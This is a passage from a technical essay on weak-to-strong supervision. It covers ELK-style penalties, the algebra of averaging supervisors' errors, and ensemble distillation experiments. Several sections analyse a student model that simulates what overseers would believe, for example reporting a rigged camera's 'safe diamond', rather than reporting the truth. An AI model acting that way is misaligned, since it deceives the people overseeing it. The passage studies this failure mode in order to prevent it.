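A small calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose training minimises

total loss = share of labels missed + λ × cost

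where λ sets how heavily cost counts. A perfect simulator misses no labels. A perfectly truthful student misses exactly the wrong ones, a share ε. Training therefore prefers the truthful student when

λ × (cost of simulating − cost of reporting the truth) > ε

If the left-hand side is 0.05, training favors simulating a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time, but favors the truth when the supervisor is wrong only 2% of the time. So a stronger supervisor can help by being harder to simulate or by making fewer errors. Fewer errors can help even if simulation gets no harder, as long as it was already harder than giving the truth.

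Christiano and colleagues call this room for mistakes a margin of error, and they were cautious about its size. They reasoned that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training can tolerate error rates well below 1 in 10,000. If it takes a billion examples, the rate might have to be near 1 in a billion. Both rates are far lower than any in the weak-to-strong experiments, where supervisors are often wrong on a quarter of the items or more.

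### A better supervisor to simulate

Without a penalty on cost, strengthening the supervisor may only change whom the student simulates. Christiano and colleagues worked through this in stages.

The first proposal was to replace the person watching the video with the person operating the vault. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. If the operator writes the labels, a student that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

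The counterexample is a student that simulates an ideal observer who checks all hundred. It matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor can detect the trick, but it still fails on an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

Next they supposed that the operator had honest AI assistants that extend human understanding. The objection was that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science. The assisted humans could then know less than the predictor with any practical amount of resources. The student could still learn to simulate the best-informed humans available, though it would make fewer mistakes than one that simulated unassisted people.

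### When simulating is the cheaper option

A penalty on cost is meant to break this pattern. Christiano and colleagues considered several versions.

Penalising complexity favours the translator until the predictor becomes very large. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while a translator only has to encode how each human concept appears in the predictor. But translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, and the model of the person doesn't.

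They illustrated this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their version, people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. The translator must store the full cell pattern of each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, so its complexity grows more slowly. For large enough objects, simulating the person is simpler than translating, and a similar argument shows it is also faster.

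Penalising computation time favours the translator, because it can reuse work that the predictor has already done, while a simulator has to reason through the human's view of the scene to answer even one question. But this reasoning may be easy on the questions that come up in training. Some questions are hard, such as what an encrypted message says, but both students could be equally unable to answer those. Christiano and colleagues thought this objection left more hope than their earlier ones, because somebody might find training questions that are hard only for the simulator.

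One strategy is to penalise the student for relying on information that the predictor computes late. The predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera shows, so a student that relies on the finished video is suspect. But what people will believe can be settled before the facts are. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond, and will then steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet settled whether the robber will steal it. The student can avoid the penalty by answering "safe" at that point.

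Penalising inconsistent answers could make imitation harder. A simulator that treats each question separately may give answers that look inconsistent together, such as reporting tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the clues are hidden. To avoid this, it has to consider many other scenes, which takes more computation. However, it might manage with a rough model only slightly richer than the human's. If the human's model has size N, the rough one 2N and the predictor's 10¹² × N, the student can consult the rough model many times and still do less computation than a translator.

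Another idea is to test whether a reporter helps somebody predict human answers, on the assumption that only a simulator would. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this test could fail. A simulator could be so scrambled internally that it performs badly on the prediction tests, and unscrambling it could be harder than building a model of humans from scratch. The test then would not show which of the two students training has produced.

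These arguments describe worst-case situations in which a penalty would fail. No one has observed these situations, and Christiano and colleagues still recommended using several of the penalties in practice. The more immediate problem is that ordinary finetuning hardly applies them. A standard network runs through the same layers for every question, so a time penalty has no effect unless the student can choose how long to compute. Weight decay, one of the complexity penalties Christiano and colleagues had in mind, is easy to apply, but Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement when they increased it.

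Simulating the supervisor may also be easier than it looks, because a predictor trained on a world full of people already needs a good model of them. Christiano and colleagues expected that a reporter trained together with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse that model. They set the problem aside because they thought a student that builds its own model of people would be harder to rule out. But reuse seems the more pressing worry for a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, since it would only need to consult a model it already has.

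### Copying only the cheap errors

The calculation above compares a student that copies everything with one that copies nothing. Real students can mix the two. A student that mostly reports the truth could add a single rule, such as "call long answers correct", if

share of labels that the rule explains > λ × extra cost of the rule

Having a supervisor reason for longer doesn't make its bias harder to learn if the extra reasoning doesn't correct that bias. An expert panel that deliberates for an hour is hard to simulate in full, but if it still favours long answers, a student can learn that bias as easily as it could from an individual with the same bias.

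Similarly, the student in the robber counterexample may be able to report the truth and may depart from it only when a shortcut saves time. Christiano and colleagues would count that as progress, because they hoped to separate the truthful part from the shortcuts afterwards. A developer who uses the student's answers without this separation gets the shortcuts too.

### One network in place of many

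A supervisor that takes more compute to run may not take more compute to simulate, because the student only has to predict the supervisor's result, which it can do without following the same procedure.

In knowledge distillation, a student trains on a teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than its final answers. Hinton and colleagues made the method well known in 2015. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) recounts that they credited earlier work by Bucilă and colleagues with showing that a single small model can learn what a large ensemble has learned. If ten networks can be compressed into one, the student needs only one network's worth of computation, however much the ensemble needs. Averaged probabilities may even help the student, because they show where the networks disagree.

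The same 2021 paper measured fidelity, which is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, and found that students often predict very differently from their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, the teacher and student were both ResNet-56 networks, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100 images. As the researchers added artificially generated images to the distillation set, the student matched its teacher more closely but became less accurate on the test set.

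The student had difficulty imitating its teacher, but the compute needed to run the teacher can't explain this, because both were the same kind of network. With more data, the student matched its teacher more closely, but still not fully. That fits the finding for single supervisors that more labels can mean more copying, although the artificial images may have harmed accuracy in other ways. The experiment measured overall agreement and accuracy, not which mistakes the student repeated.

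Later work confirms that imperfect matching is common, but casts doubt on whether it helps. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture, at several dataset sizes. Students never gave the same top answer as their teachers on every test item, but greater agreement correlated strongly with larger gains from distillation. One of the paper's measures subtracts the agreement of a comparison student trained on the same amount of data, much as excess copying subtracts the mistakes of a truth-trained student. However, it covers all items, not just the teacher's mistakes.

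*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought student language models closer to their teachers than plain finetuning did on mathematical reasoning and instruction following. The correlation between closeness and student performance was weak and not statistically significant. Closeness was measured by overlapping wording or similar sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. These scores are weak evidence of whether students copy errors, because two models can word the same mistake differently or reach different answers in similar words.

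The results are easier to reconcile if the effect of agreement depends on whether the student or the teacher knows more. A student with little data gains by agreeing more with a better-informed teacher. The 2021 paper reports this for large models, where a big accuracy gap remained between student and teacher and higher fidelity went with better generalization. In weak-to-strong training, the student is usually the more capable model, so further agreement is more likely to come from copying the supervisor's mistakes. None of these experiments tested that case, and none shows that a student that fails to match its teacher has learned the truth, since it may have made different mistakes.

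### Making the labels noisy on purpose

Making labels harder to imitate isn't enough to improve a student's performance. If it were, developers could scramble some of the labels instead of using a committee. Burns and colleagues tried something close to this in the noise test on real weak labels mentioned earlier (Appendix B of their paper). Their students simulated the labels less well, but final performance did not improve. The result doesn't include a repeat rate.

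The likely reason is the same as in the linear-probe experiment, where the student averaged out random flips and kept the predictable errors. Suppose a supervisor answers every short two-answer question correctly and every long one wrongly. Flipping 20% of its labels at random makes them harder to simulate, lowering the best possible agreement from 100% to 80%. But the student that predicts the labels best still gets every long question wrong, so it copies just as many errors.

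Ensembling can make a supervisor easier to imitate. Suppose five supervisors share a bias against long questions, and each also slips at random on 20% of items. A student can agree with any one of them at most 80% of the time. If the slips are independent, the majority vote departs from the shared pattern on only about 6% of items, so a student can agree with the committee up to about 94% of the time. The committee is more accurate than each member on short questions, but on long ones it is wrong about 94% of the time, up from 80%, because voting removes most of the random slips and keeps the shared errors.

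### Accuracy, running cost and predictable errors

A stronger supervisor involves at least three properties that can change separately: how much compute it uses, how accurate it is, and how predictable its errors are. These are often lumped together in the argument that a stronger supervisor is harder to imitate because it uses more compute. Ten identical copies of a network use ten times as much compute as one but give the same answers. An answer key is perfectly accurate and takes almost no compute to consult. A coin toss also takes almost no compute, but nobody can predict its errors.

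The usual ways of strengthening a supervisor change different combinations of these properties. The entries below are expectations based on how each method works, not measurements.

| Method | Accuracy of the labels | Cost of running the supervisor | How predictable its errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling | Usually rises | Rises with the number of members | Probably rises, as random slips cancel and shared errors remain |
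| AI assistance | Rises if the advice is good and the person uses it well | Rises | Could go either way, depending on whether the assistant removes simple biases or adds its own |
| Bootstrapping chain | Rises if each model improves on the one before | Rises, because a larger model writes the final labels | May rise, as the last supervisor resembles the student more |
| Added random noise | Falls | Hardly changes | Single labels become less predictable, but the systematic errors stay |

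Of the three, the computation needed to run the supervisor is the least connected to copying. It matters only if no shortcut predicts the supervisor's answers and the student can find the truth with less computation than it needs to predict those answers. A chess program that misjudges a position because it looks only eight moves ahead may come close to meeting the first condition, since predicting its blunders could require a similar search. But finding the right move probably takes an even deeper search, so the second condition would fail. The student would need to have learned the right move for some other reason, as the predictor in the diamond story learned about the theft in order to predict the video.

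A supervisor's accuracy helps more reliably than its being hard to imitate, because accuracy also reduces the penalty a truthful student incurs for disagreeing with the supervisor's labels. Much still depends on which errors remain.

Christiano and colleagues also suggested making a supervisor less predictable, without making it slower, by training some reporters on data that the predictor has never seen. The predictor then can't reliably predict what the human evaluators are able to detect. They recommended using labels from different people, who might make different mistakes, and a small number of extremely careful labels. Their proposed ensemble was mainly made up of students. A developer would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. One such report would be enough because a reporter that contradicts what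 a person would have said is unlikely to be simulating that person. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or for being different. It also doesn't apply to a committee of supervisors that decides by majority vote, because a single dissenting supervisor would be outvoted.

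## Which errors does averaging several supervisors remove?

Averaging the answers of several supervisors cancels mistakes that differ between supervisors but leaves those they all make. How much this helps the student depends on how many of the cancelled mistakes the student would otherwise have copied.

The algebra is simplest when the answers are numbers, such as probabilities or essay marks, and the error is the squared distance from the truth, averaged over all questions.

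### Shared and individual errors

Write supervisor j's error on a question as s + d_j. Here s is the shared error, the same for every supervisor, and d_j is that supervisor's individual error. Let S be the average of s² over all questions and D the average of d_j², and suppose that D is the same for every supervisor. The average answer of m supervisors is then off by

s + (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_m) ÷ m

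Squaring this gives s², the squares of the individual errors, and products of different errors. If the individual errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the shared error, the products average out to zero. That leaves m squares of average size D, divided by m²:

error of the averaged supervisor = S + D ÷ m

Ten supervisors therefore leave a tenth of the individual error and all of the shared error.

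*Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) derives the same formula for a student that learns mathematical reasoning from several teacher models. Applying it to written solutions is questionable, because the average of two solutions isn't a solution. In one of the paper's examples, one teacher uses Lagrange multipliers and the other changes the variables. The student scored 36.0 with two teachers and 32.8 with one on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That comparison measured accuracy rather than copied errors, so it doesn't show that cancelled biases caused the gain.

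Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, review an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose the truth is 10 and two supervisors answer 13 and 9. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. Their average answer is 11, with a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 is the spread of the answers, measured as their average squared distance from 11, since each lies 2 away.

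Anyone can calculate the spread without an answer key, but it reflects only the errors that the supervisors don't share. If both supervisors had answered 3 points higher, the spread would still be 4, but the error of their average would be 16. This is partly why, as Li and Cai prove, unlabelled data can't show which supervisors a student should learn from.

The identity holds only for squared error and a plain average. When answers are either right or wrong, Wood and colleagues find that the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answers. With three independent voters, the majority is right about 65% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

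Individual errors are also rarely uncorrelated in practice. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) names shared training data and similar architectures as likely reasons. *DICE* (2021) gives the general formula, which it credits to Ueda and Nakano (1996). If every pair of supervisors has the same correlation ρ between their d's, it becomes

error of the averaged supervisor = S + D × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m)

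The amount ρD remains however many supervisors are added, so for an ensemble it is effectively shared. Averaging m correlated supervisors reduces error only as much as averaging m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. By this kind of count, the nine language-model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the ten in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) to about 3.5.

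### What the student's disagreement is worth

An earlier theorem than Li and Cai's measures the student's filtering by how far it disagrees with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

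The proof treats the truth, the supervisor and the student as three points, with squared distance as the error between them. The student is the closest point to the supervisor among the functions it can learn. If those functions form a flat space that contains the truth, the three points make a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the student. Pythagoras's theorem then gives supervisor's error = student's error + misfit. If the functions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two learnable functions is also learnable, the angle is at least 90 degrees and the equation becomes the inequality above.

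The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth and that it finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's answers over the whole distribution of questions. A second version relaxes both assumptions but adds error terms that shrink as the student's lowest attainable error falls and the number of training labels grows.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The gain was close to the misfit in both. They also tried using the result to choose among students of different supervisors, picking the one with the smallest supervisor error minus misfit. On one molecular dataset, this picked the best of eight students. That student's error was 1.07, above the 0.90 the simple inequality allows, so the extra terms were not negligible. The experiments measured squared error and did not trace individual mistakes.

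Disagreeing with the supervisor improves the student's accuracy only if the student can correct the supervisor's errors. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles, with the better model supervising the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy rather than a gain. The gain also shrinks when the supervisor makes fewer errors that the student can reject, and averaging supervisors removes errors of this kind.

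### Four kinds of error

Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of error.

| | The student can learn it | The student filters it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | Averaging leaves it and the student inherits it | Averaging leaves it, but the student drops it |
| **Individual** | Averaging shrinks it, so the student inherits less | Averaging shrinks it, but the student would have dropped it anyway |

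Only individual, learnable errors give the student a benefit from averaging.

Li and Cai provide the exact formula for the linear student that finds the closest fit to its labels, which they call a projection student. Give each supervisor a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and write the weights as a list w. Then

student's error = A + w′Gw

As before, A is the error that the student would have with correct labels. G is a square table with a row and a column for each supervisor. Each entry is the average product of two supervisors' errors, after removing everything that the student filters out. For two supervisors, w′Gw is simply

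w_1² G_11 + 2 w_1 w_2 G_12 + w_2² G_22

The ensemble's own error has the same form, but its table contains the whole errors. With equal weights and individual errors that are uncorrelated in both their learnable and their filtered parts, the two formulas become

ensemble's error = S_in + S_out + (D_in + D_out) ÷ m

student's error = A + S_in + D_in ÷ m

where "in" marks the learnable part and "out" the filtered part.

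For this kind of student, averaging the supervisors' labels and training one student gives the same predictions as training one student per supervisor and averaging the students. This is because a linear learner's predictions are a linear function of its training labels.

### One supervisor against ten

Suppose the truth is within the student's reach, so A is zero. Each supervisor has a squared error of 0.20, of which 0.04 is shared and learnable, 0.06 is individual and learnable, and 0.10 is individual and filtered.

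| | 1 supervisor | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, learnable | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.0400 |
| Individual, learnable | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Individual, filtered | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| **Supervisor's error** | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.056 | 0.0416 |
| **Student's error** | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.0406 |
| Share of the supervisor's error that the student inherits | 50% | 58% | 82% | 98% |
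| Share of the inherited error that is common to all supervisors | 40% | 57% | 87% | 99% |

Averaging ten supervisors instead of using one cuts the student's error by more than half. But the student inherits 82% of the averaged supervisor's error, compared with 50% of a single supervisor's, and 87% of what it inherits is error the supervisors share, which averaging can't remove.

Averaging reduced the supervisor's error by 0.144 but the student's by only 0.054. The other 0.090, more than 60% of the supervisor's improvement, came from removing errors that the student was already not copying. Label quality is therefore a poor guide to the ensemble's value, because it greatly overstates the benefit to the student.

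PGR, calculated here from squared errors instead of accuracies, drops from 50% to 18% as the gap between supervisor and student narrows. Li and Cai prove that, for the same reason, it is a mistake to choose weights that maximise the student's gain over its supervisor. If no weight is negative, putting all the weight on one supervisor always gives the largest gain, because a single supervisor leaves the most error for the student to filter out. In the example, the gain is 0.10 with one supervisor and 0.01 with ten.

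Charikar and colleagues suggested investigating whether a student trained by several weak models could gain close to the sum of their misfits. Plain averaging can't achieve that here, because ten misfits of 0.10 add up to 1.0, and even a perfect student could improve on a single supervisor by only 0.20.

### Whether the inherited share rises or falls

The share of errors the student inherits doesn't have to rise. If the shared 0.04 were filtered instead of learnable, with everything else the same, the student's error would fall from 0.06 to 0.006 and the ensemble's from 0.20 to 0.056. The inherited share would then drop from 30% to 11%.

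With A at zero, the share is

(S_in + D_in ÷ m) ÷ (S + D ÷ m)

This is a weighted average of the learnable fraction of the shared error (S_in ÷ S) and the learnable fraction of the individual error (D_in ÷ D). Adding supervisors shifts the weight towards the first fraction, so the share rises with ensemble size if shared errors are more learnable than individual ones, and falls if they are less learnable.

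Errors that supervisors share may be easier for students to learn than other errors, at least in ensembles of small models. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) studied models that keep their pretrained features fixed and train only a linear layer on top. They measured the average squared difference between the predictions of a student trained on weak labels and those of a student trained on true labels. For numerical answers, this measure is closely related to excess copying. The difference depends on what the student's main features cover but the supervisor's do not.

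Suppose that ten small supervisors all lack the same useful feature. All ten miss the part of the answer that depends on it, and so does their average. A large student has the feature, but it can learn this shared error from their labels by giving the feature no weight. An error that comes from the quirks of one training run is less likely to align with the student's main features. Xue and colleagues show that errors outside those features don't carry over to new questions, even when the student fits the wrong training labels exactly.

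That argument describes a plausible case, but the opposite is also possible. If the supervisors share an architecture that the student doesn't, their common errors could follow patterns that the student's features don't capture. A varied committee of models might also share few errors of any kind.

### Supervisors that never make the same mistake

Li and Cai construct a case in which two supervisors have uncorrelated errors, a natural criterion for choosing an ensemble, but the student still gains nothing from averaging them.

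Their abstract example can be restated in terms of essay marking. Half of the essays are long and half are short, and half of each group arrive on even-numbered days and the rest on odd-numbered days. The student can recognise long essays but has no information about the day each one arrived.

| Essay | First supervisor's error | Second supervisor's error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, even day | +2 | 0 | +1 |
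| Long, odd day | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Short, even day | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Short, odd day | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The two supervisors never misjudge the same essay, so their errors are uncorrelated, and averaging them halves the squared error from 2 to 1, as the formula for individual errors predicts. But a student trained on the first supervisor alone can't tell the two kinds of long essay apart, so it learns to score every long essay 1 point too high and every short one 1 point too low. Students trained on the second supervisor or on both learn the same thing, so the student's squared error is 1 in all three cases.

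The supervisors share a bias in favour of long essays. The effect of the day lowers the correlation between their errors on individual essays, but the student doesn't learn that effect and still copies the shared bias. A low correlation between supervisors' errors is therefore weak evidence that averaging will help a student, because the correlation that matters is between the parts of the errors that the student can learn.

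Li and Cai describe a second supervisor that is less accurate than the first and would make the ensemble worse at any weight. But a student trained on it alone inherits none of its error, because all of that error is of a kind the student filters out.

### Weighting supervisors by their accuracy

The same problem affects ensembles that give more weight to better supervisors. If the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate ensemble gives each supervisor a weight inversely proportional to its squared error. Li and Cai show that these weights can be arbitrarily bad for the student.

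The construction uses two supervisors. In one version, the first has a learnable error of 0.01 and a filtered error of 100, while the second has a learnable error of 1 and a filtered error of 0.01. The second looks about a hundred times better, but the student would ignore nearly all of the first supervisor's error.

| Weight on the first and second supervisor | Ensemble's error | Error the student inherits |
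|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% (best for the ensemble) | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 50% and 50% | 25.3 | 0.25 |
| 99% and 1% (best for the student) | 98.0 | 0.0099 |

Weighting by accuracy leaves the student with about 99 times as much inherited error as necessary. Even equal weights are better for the student, although they make the ensemble 25 times worse. Making the first supervisor's learnable error smaller and its filtered error larger raises the 99-fold ratio without limit. But if no weight is negative, the extra error can't exceed the largest learnable error of any single supervisor.

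Li and Cai prove that the supervisors' errors and the correlations between each pair of them don't determine the student's error. With enough dimensions inside and outside the student's reach, the student's error could lie anywhere between A, if the student filters out all of the ensemble's error, and A plus the ensemble's entire error, if the student inherits all of it.

It isn't clear how often real supervisors come close to these cases. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real ensembles show the same gap.

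### Where the formulas stop applying

The exact results hold only for a linear learner with squared error and fixed features. Finetuning a whole network changes its features, and the resulting features may depend on the labels. An ensemble's labels could then change which errors the student can learn, as well as how large those errors are. Retuning the training settings for each set of labels also makes the formulas invalid.

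Xue and colleagues give reasons to think that linear models are still informative. Developers often train just a linear layer on a large model's features, and some research finds that finetuning a language model behaves much like training a linear model. When they finetuned whole networks, their measure, calculated without correct labels, tracked how well students did across several language tasks and 52 language models. Those experiments tested single supervisors and measured overall performance.

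The rule that a supervisor's errors can only hurt also fails for some linear students. Many training methods shrink predictions towards zero. Li and Cai give an extreme example, a student that halves whatever it learns. If the true answer is 1, this student answers 0.5 when trained on correct labels, a squared error of 0.25. When trained by a supervisor that wrongly answers 2, it answers 1, which is correct. Averaging away that supervisor's error would therefore make this student less accurate.

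Squared error is also a poor measure of how many mistakes a student copies. In the example with ten supervisors, suppose the answers are probabilities on two-answer questions. The shared error of 0.04 could mean that every supervisor is certain of the wrong answer on 4% of the questions, and the student copies all of those mistakes. It could also mean that every supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 80% on every question, in which case the student copies the same squared error but no wrong answers.

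## Do students of ensembles copy fewer errors in experiments?

In experiments, ensembling often makes a supervisor a little more accurate, and its student sometimes improves too. Whether the student copies fewer errors is mostly unknown, because researchers have judged ensembles by accuracy or PGR rather than by which mistakes the student repeats. A few published figures still give some evidence about copying, especially where an ensemble is about as accurate as a single supervisor.

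### Bagging and boosting GPT-2 models

In 2024, Sang and colleagues ran an early test on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They paired each of 1,000 test questions with one right and one wrong answer, which made 2,000 items. The models judged whether each answer was correct. The supervisors were GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, and the students were larger GPT-2 models.

Bagging trains each member of an ensemble on a different random sample of the data, then combines their answers. The GPT2-small ensemble had 17 members, each trained on 10,000 items drawn with replacement from the 10,000 available, so each sample repeated some items and left out others. A second ensemble combined seven GPT2-medium models trained in the same way. A third combined 13 classifiers, each using a different internal layer of GPT2-medium as input.

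| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | GPT2-medium student | GPT2-large student | GPT2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT2-small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 bagged GPT2-smalls | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT2-medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 bagged GPT2-mediums | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 layers of GPT2-medium | 71.9% | – | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. With 2,000 items and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is

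√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 1.0 point

The standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and somewhat less if they fail on the same items. Differences below about 2 points could therefore easily be due to chance, even ignoring variation between training runs.

By that standard, the 2.8-point gain of the GPT2-small ensemble is probably more than luck with the test items, and the gains of the two GPT2-medium ensembles are borderline. The students gained between 0 and 1.9 points, and none of these gains is convincing alone. Sang and colleagues noted that combining layers gave a better supervisor than bootstrap sampling but a worse GPT2-XL student, and suggested that this was because bootstrap sampling had kept the ensemble members more diverse. But the supervisors differ by 0.5 points and the students by 0.7, so both differences may be due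 to chance.

Boosting trains an ensemble's members in sequence, with each new member trained to focus on the earlier ones' errors. It barely helped in these experiments. AdaBoost raised the GPT2-small supervisor's accuracy from 68.5% to 68.6%, and gradient boosting raised it to 69.5%. The students' accuracies changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Later members were close to guessing, with the third AdaBoost model at 52% and the fifth gradient-boosting model at about 54%.

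The boosting results also cast doubt on the bagging gain. The single GPT2-small used as the boosting baseline scored 68.5%, and the first model in the gradient-boosting sequence, also a single GPT2-small, scored 69.2%. The bagging baseline scored only 66.1%. If the training settings were otherwise alike, single models of the same kind differed by about 3 points, which is as much as bagging 17 of them seemed to add.

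### Seventeen small models against one medium one

Sang and colleagues' results happen to include two comparisons between an ensemble and a single supervisor of nearly equal accuracy. An ensemble of 17 bagged GPT2-smalls was right on 68.9% of items, and the single GPT2-small from the boosting experiment was right on 68.5%. The GPT2-medium, GPT2-large and GPT2-XL students scored 67.8%, 68.8% and 68.2% under the ensemble, and 67.2%, 68.0% and 68.5% under the single model. Students therefore did about as well under one small model as under 17 when the supervisors were nearly equally accurate.

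The other comparison shows a larger difference. One GPT2-medium was about as accurate (69.4%) as the ensemble of 17 GPT2-smalls, but its GPT2-XL student reached 73.0%, while the ensemble's student reached 68.2%. That 4.8-point gap is more than three standard errors. Both students have the same ceiling, a GPT2-XL trained on correct labels, so the ensemble's student made more errors beyond those that such a model would make.

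Supervisor accuracy can't explain the gap, so something else about the labels presumably does. One possible cause is that the mistakes all GPT2-smalls share are easier for a larger student to learn than those of a GPT2-medium. But the comparison used only one run of each, the training settings may have differed, and the labels also included the supervisors' confidence, which could have helped or hurt independently of the mistakes. Without the answers to individual items, nobody can tell how many of the extra mistakes were copied.

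### Boosting token by token

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It adapts AdaBoost to models that write their answers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

1. Finetune a small model, the first "expert", on correctly labelled answers.
2. Give more weight to the answer tokens that it predicts wrongly.
3. Sample tokens according to those weights, put them back into their sentences, and train a new copy of the small model on the sampled tokens only.
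4. Repeat for up to five rounds, stopping early if a new expert does no better than the original pretrained model.
5. To label a new question, add up the experts' probabilities for each next token, weighting each expert by its vote.

If ε is an expert's error rate on the weighted tokens and ε_pre is the error rate of the pretrained model, the expert's vote is

vote = log((1 − ε) ÷ ε) − log((1 − ε_pre) ÷ ε_pre)

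An expert therefore gets a positive vote as soon as it improves on the pretrained model, even if it is wrong more than half the time. If the pretrained model gets 80% of tokens wrong, an expert that gets 70% wrong has a vote of about 0.54, and one that gets 50% wrong has a vote of about 1.39.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B as the supervisor and Qwen2.5-7B as the student, on multiple-choice questions about science (ARC), cause and effect (Quartz) and mathematics (Math-mc). With a random split, the supervisor learned from half of the questions and labelled the other half. With an easy-to-hard split, it learned from easy questions and labelled hard ones. PGR in the table below is calculated from the accuracies.

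| Questions | Supervisor: one expert → ensemble | Student: one expert → ensemble | Truth-trained student | PGR: one expert → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.0% → 57.0% | 56.7% → 58.7% | 59.4% | 51% → 71% |
| Quartz, random | 81.3% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 88.1% | 88.8% | 49% → 81% |
| Math-mc, random | 61.7% → 64.0% | 62.9% → 65.0% | 65.9% | 28% → 53% |
| ARC, easy to hard | 43.0% → 45.8% | 45.4% → 46.7% | 51.2% | 29% → 17% |
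| Quartz, easy to hard | 81.0% → 82.0% | 83.3% → 85.7% | 87.5% | 35% → 67% |

(The table leaves out the easy-to-hard results for Math-mc, because the paper gives two different figures for the student's gain, 1.17 points in the text and 3.88 in its results.)

The students gained 1.3 to 3.2 points. PGR also rose in four of the five rows, unlike in the earlier example with ten averaged supervisors.

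Agrawal and colleagues also trained these students on the correctly labelled questions from which the experts had learned. A 7B model trained only on those questions scored 56.0% on ARC, 83.5% on Quartz and 62.9% on Math-mc with the random split. Adding one expert's labels raised these scores by 0.7, 1.5 and 0.0 points, while adding the ensemble's labels raised them by 2.7, 4.6 and 2.1. The ensemble's labels were more useful, but this is a weak test of copying because a student that sees so many correct labels is less likely to learn the supervisor's errors.

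The results measure accuracy and PGR, not copied errors. A student close to the ceiling might still have copied quite a few mistakes, because its distance from the ceiling is a net figure:

student's error − truth-trained error = items only the student gets wrong − items only the truth-trained student gets wrong

Copied mistakes add to the first group. If the student also learns from the supervisor how to correctly answer some questions that the truth-trained student gets wrong, those questions add to the second group and hide the copying.

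Agrawal and colleagues also tested giving five experts equal votes. For Qwen2.5-3B, this lowered accuracy by about 5 points on Quartz with either split, and on Math-mc with the random split. But this kind of training makes later experts specialise in what the earlier ones found hard, so the experts are not meant to count equally. We can therefore infer little from the drop about bagging, or about whether plain averaging harms language models.

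Agrawal and colleagues also repeated the SciQ experiment with ordinary AdaBoost. They report average student gains of 6.5% with a random split and 3% with an easy-to-hard split, and one GPT2-large student even beat its counterpart trained on true labels. Sang and colleagues, however, found no benefit from AdaBoost with the same dataset and family of supervisors. The reason for this difference is unclear, but the difference suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details of the training.

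### Better students from labels that were no more accurate

Agrawal and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of Pythia models on Quartz, with three runs of each. These students trained only on the supervisor's labels. The results include the ensemble's accuracy on the questions it labelled for the student, so they are the paper's nearest equivalent to a comparison at equal label accuracy.

With the random split, all 15 students did better under the ensemble than under one expert, although the ensemble's labels were more accurate than the single expert's in seven pairs and less accurate in eight. With the easy-to-hard split, 13 students did better under the ensemble, although its labels were less accurate in 12 pairs. The four pairs below are from the random split, with standard errors for the students.

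| Supervisor and student | Label accuracy: one expert → ensemble | Student accuracy: one expert → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M and 2.8B | 55.9% → 55.3% | 55.7% ± 0.7 → 59.0% ± 0.9 |
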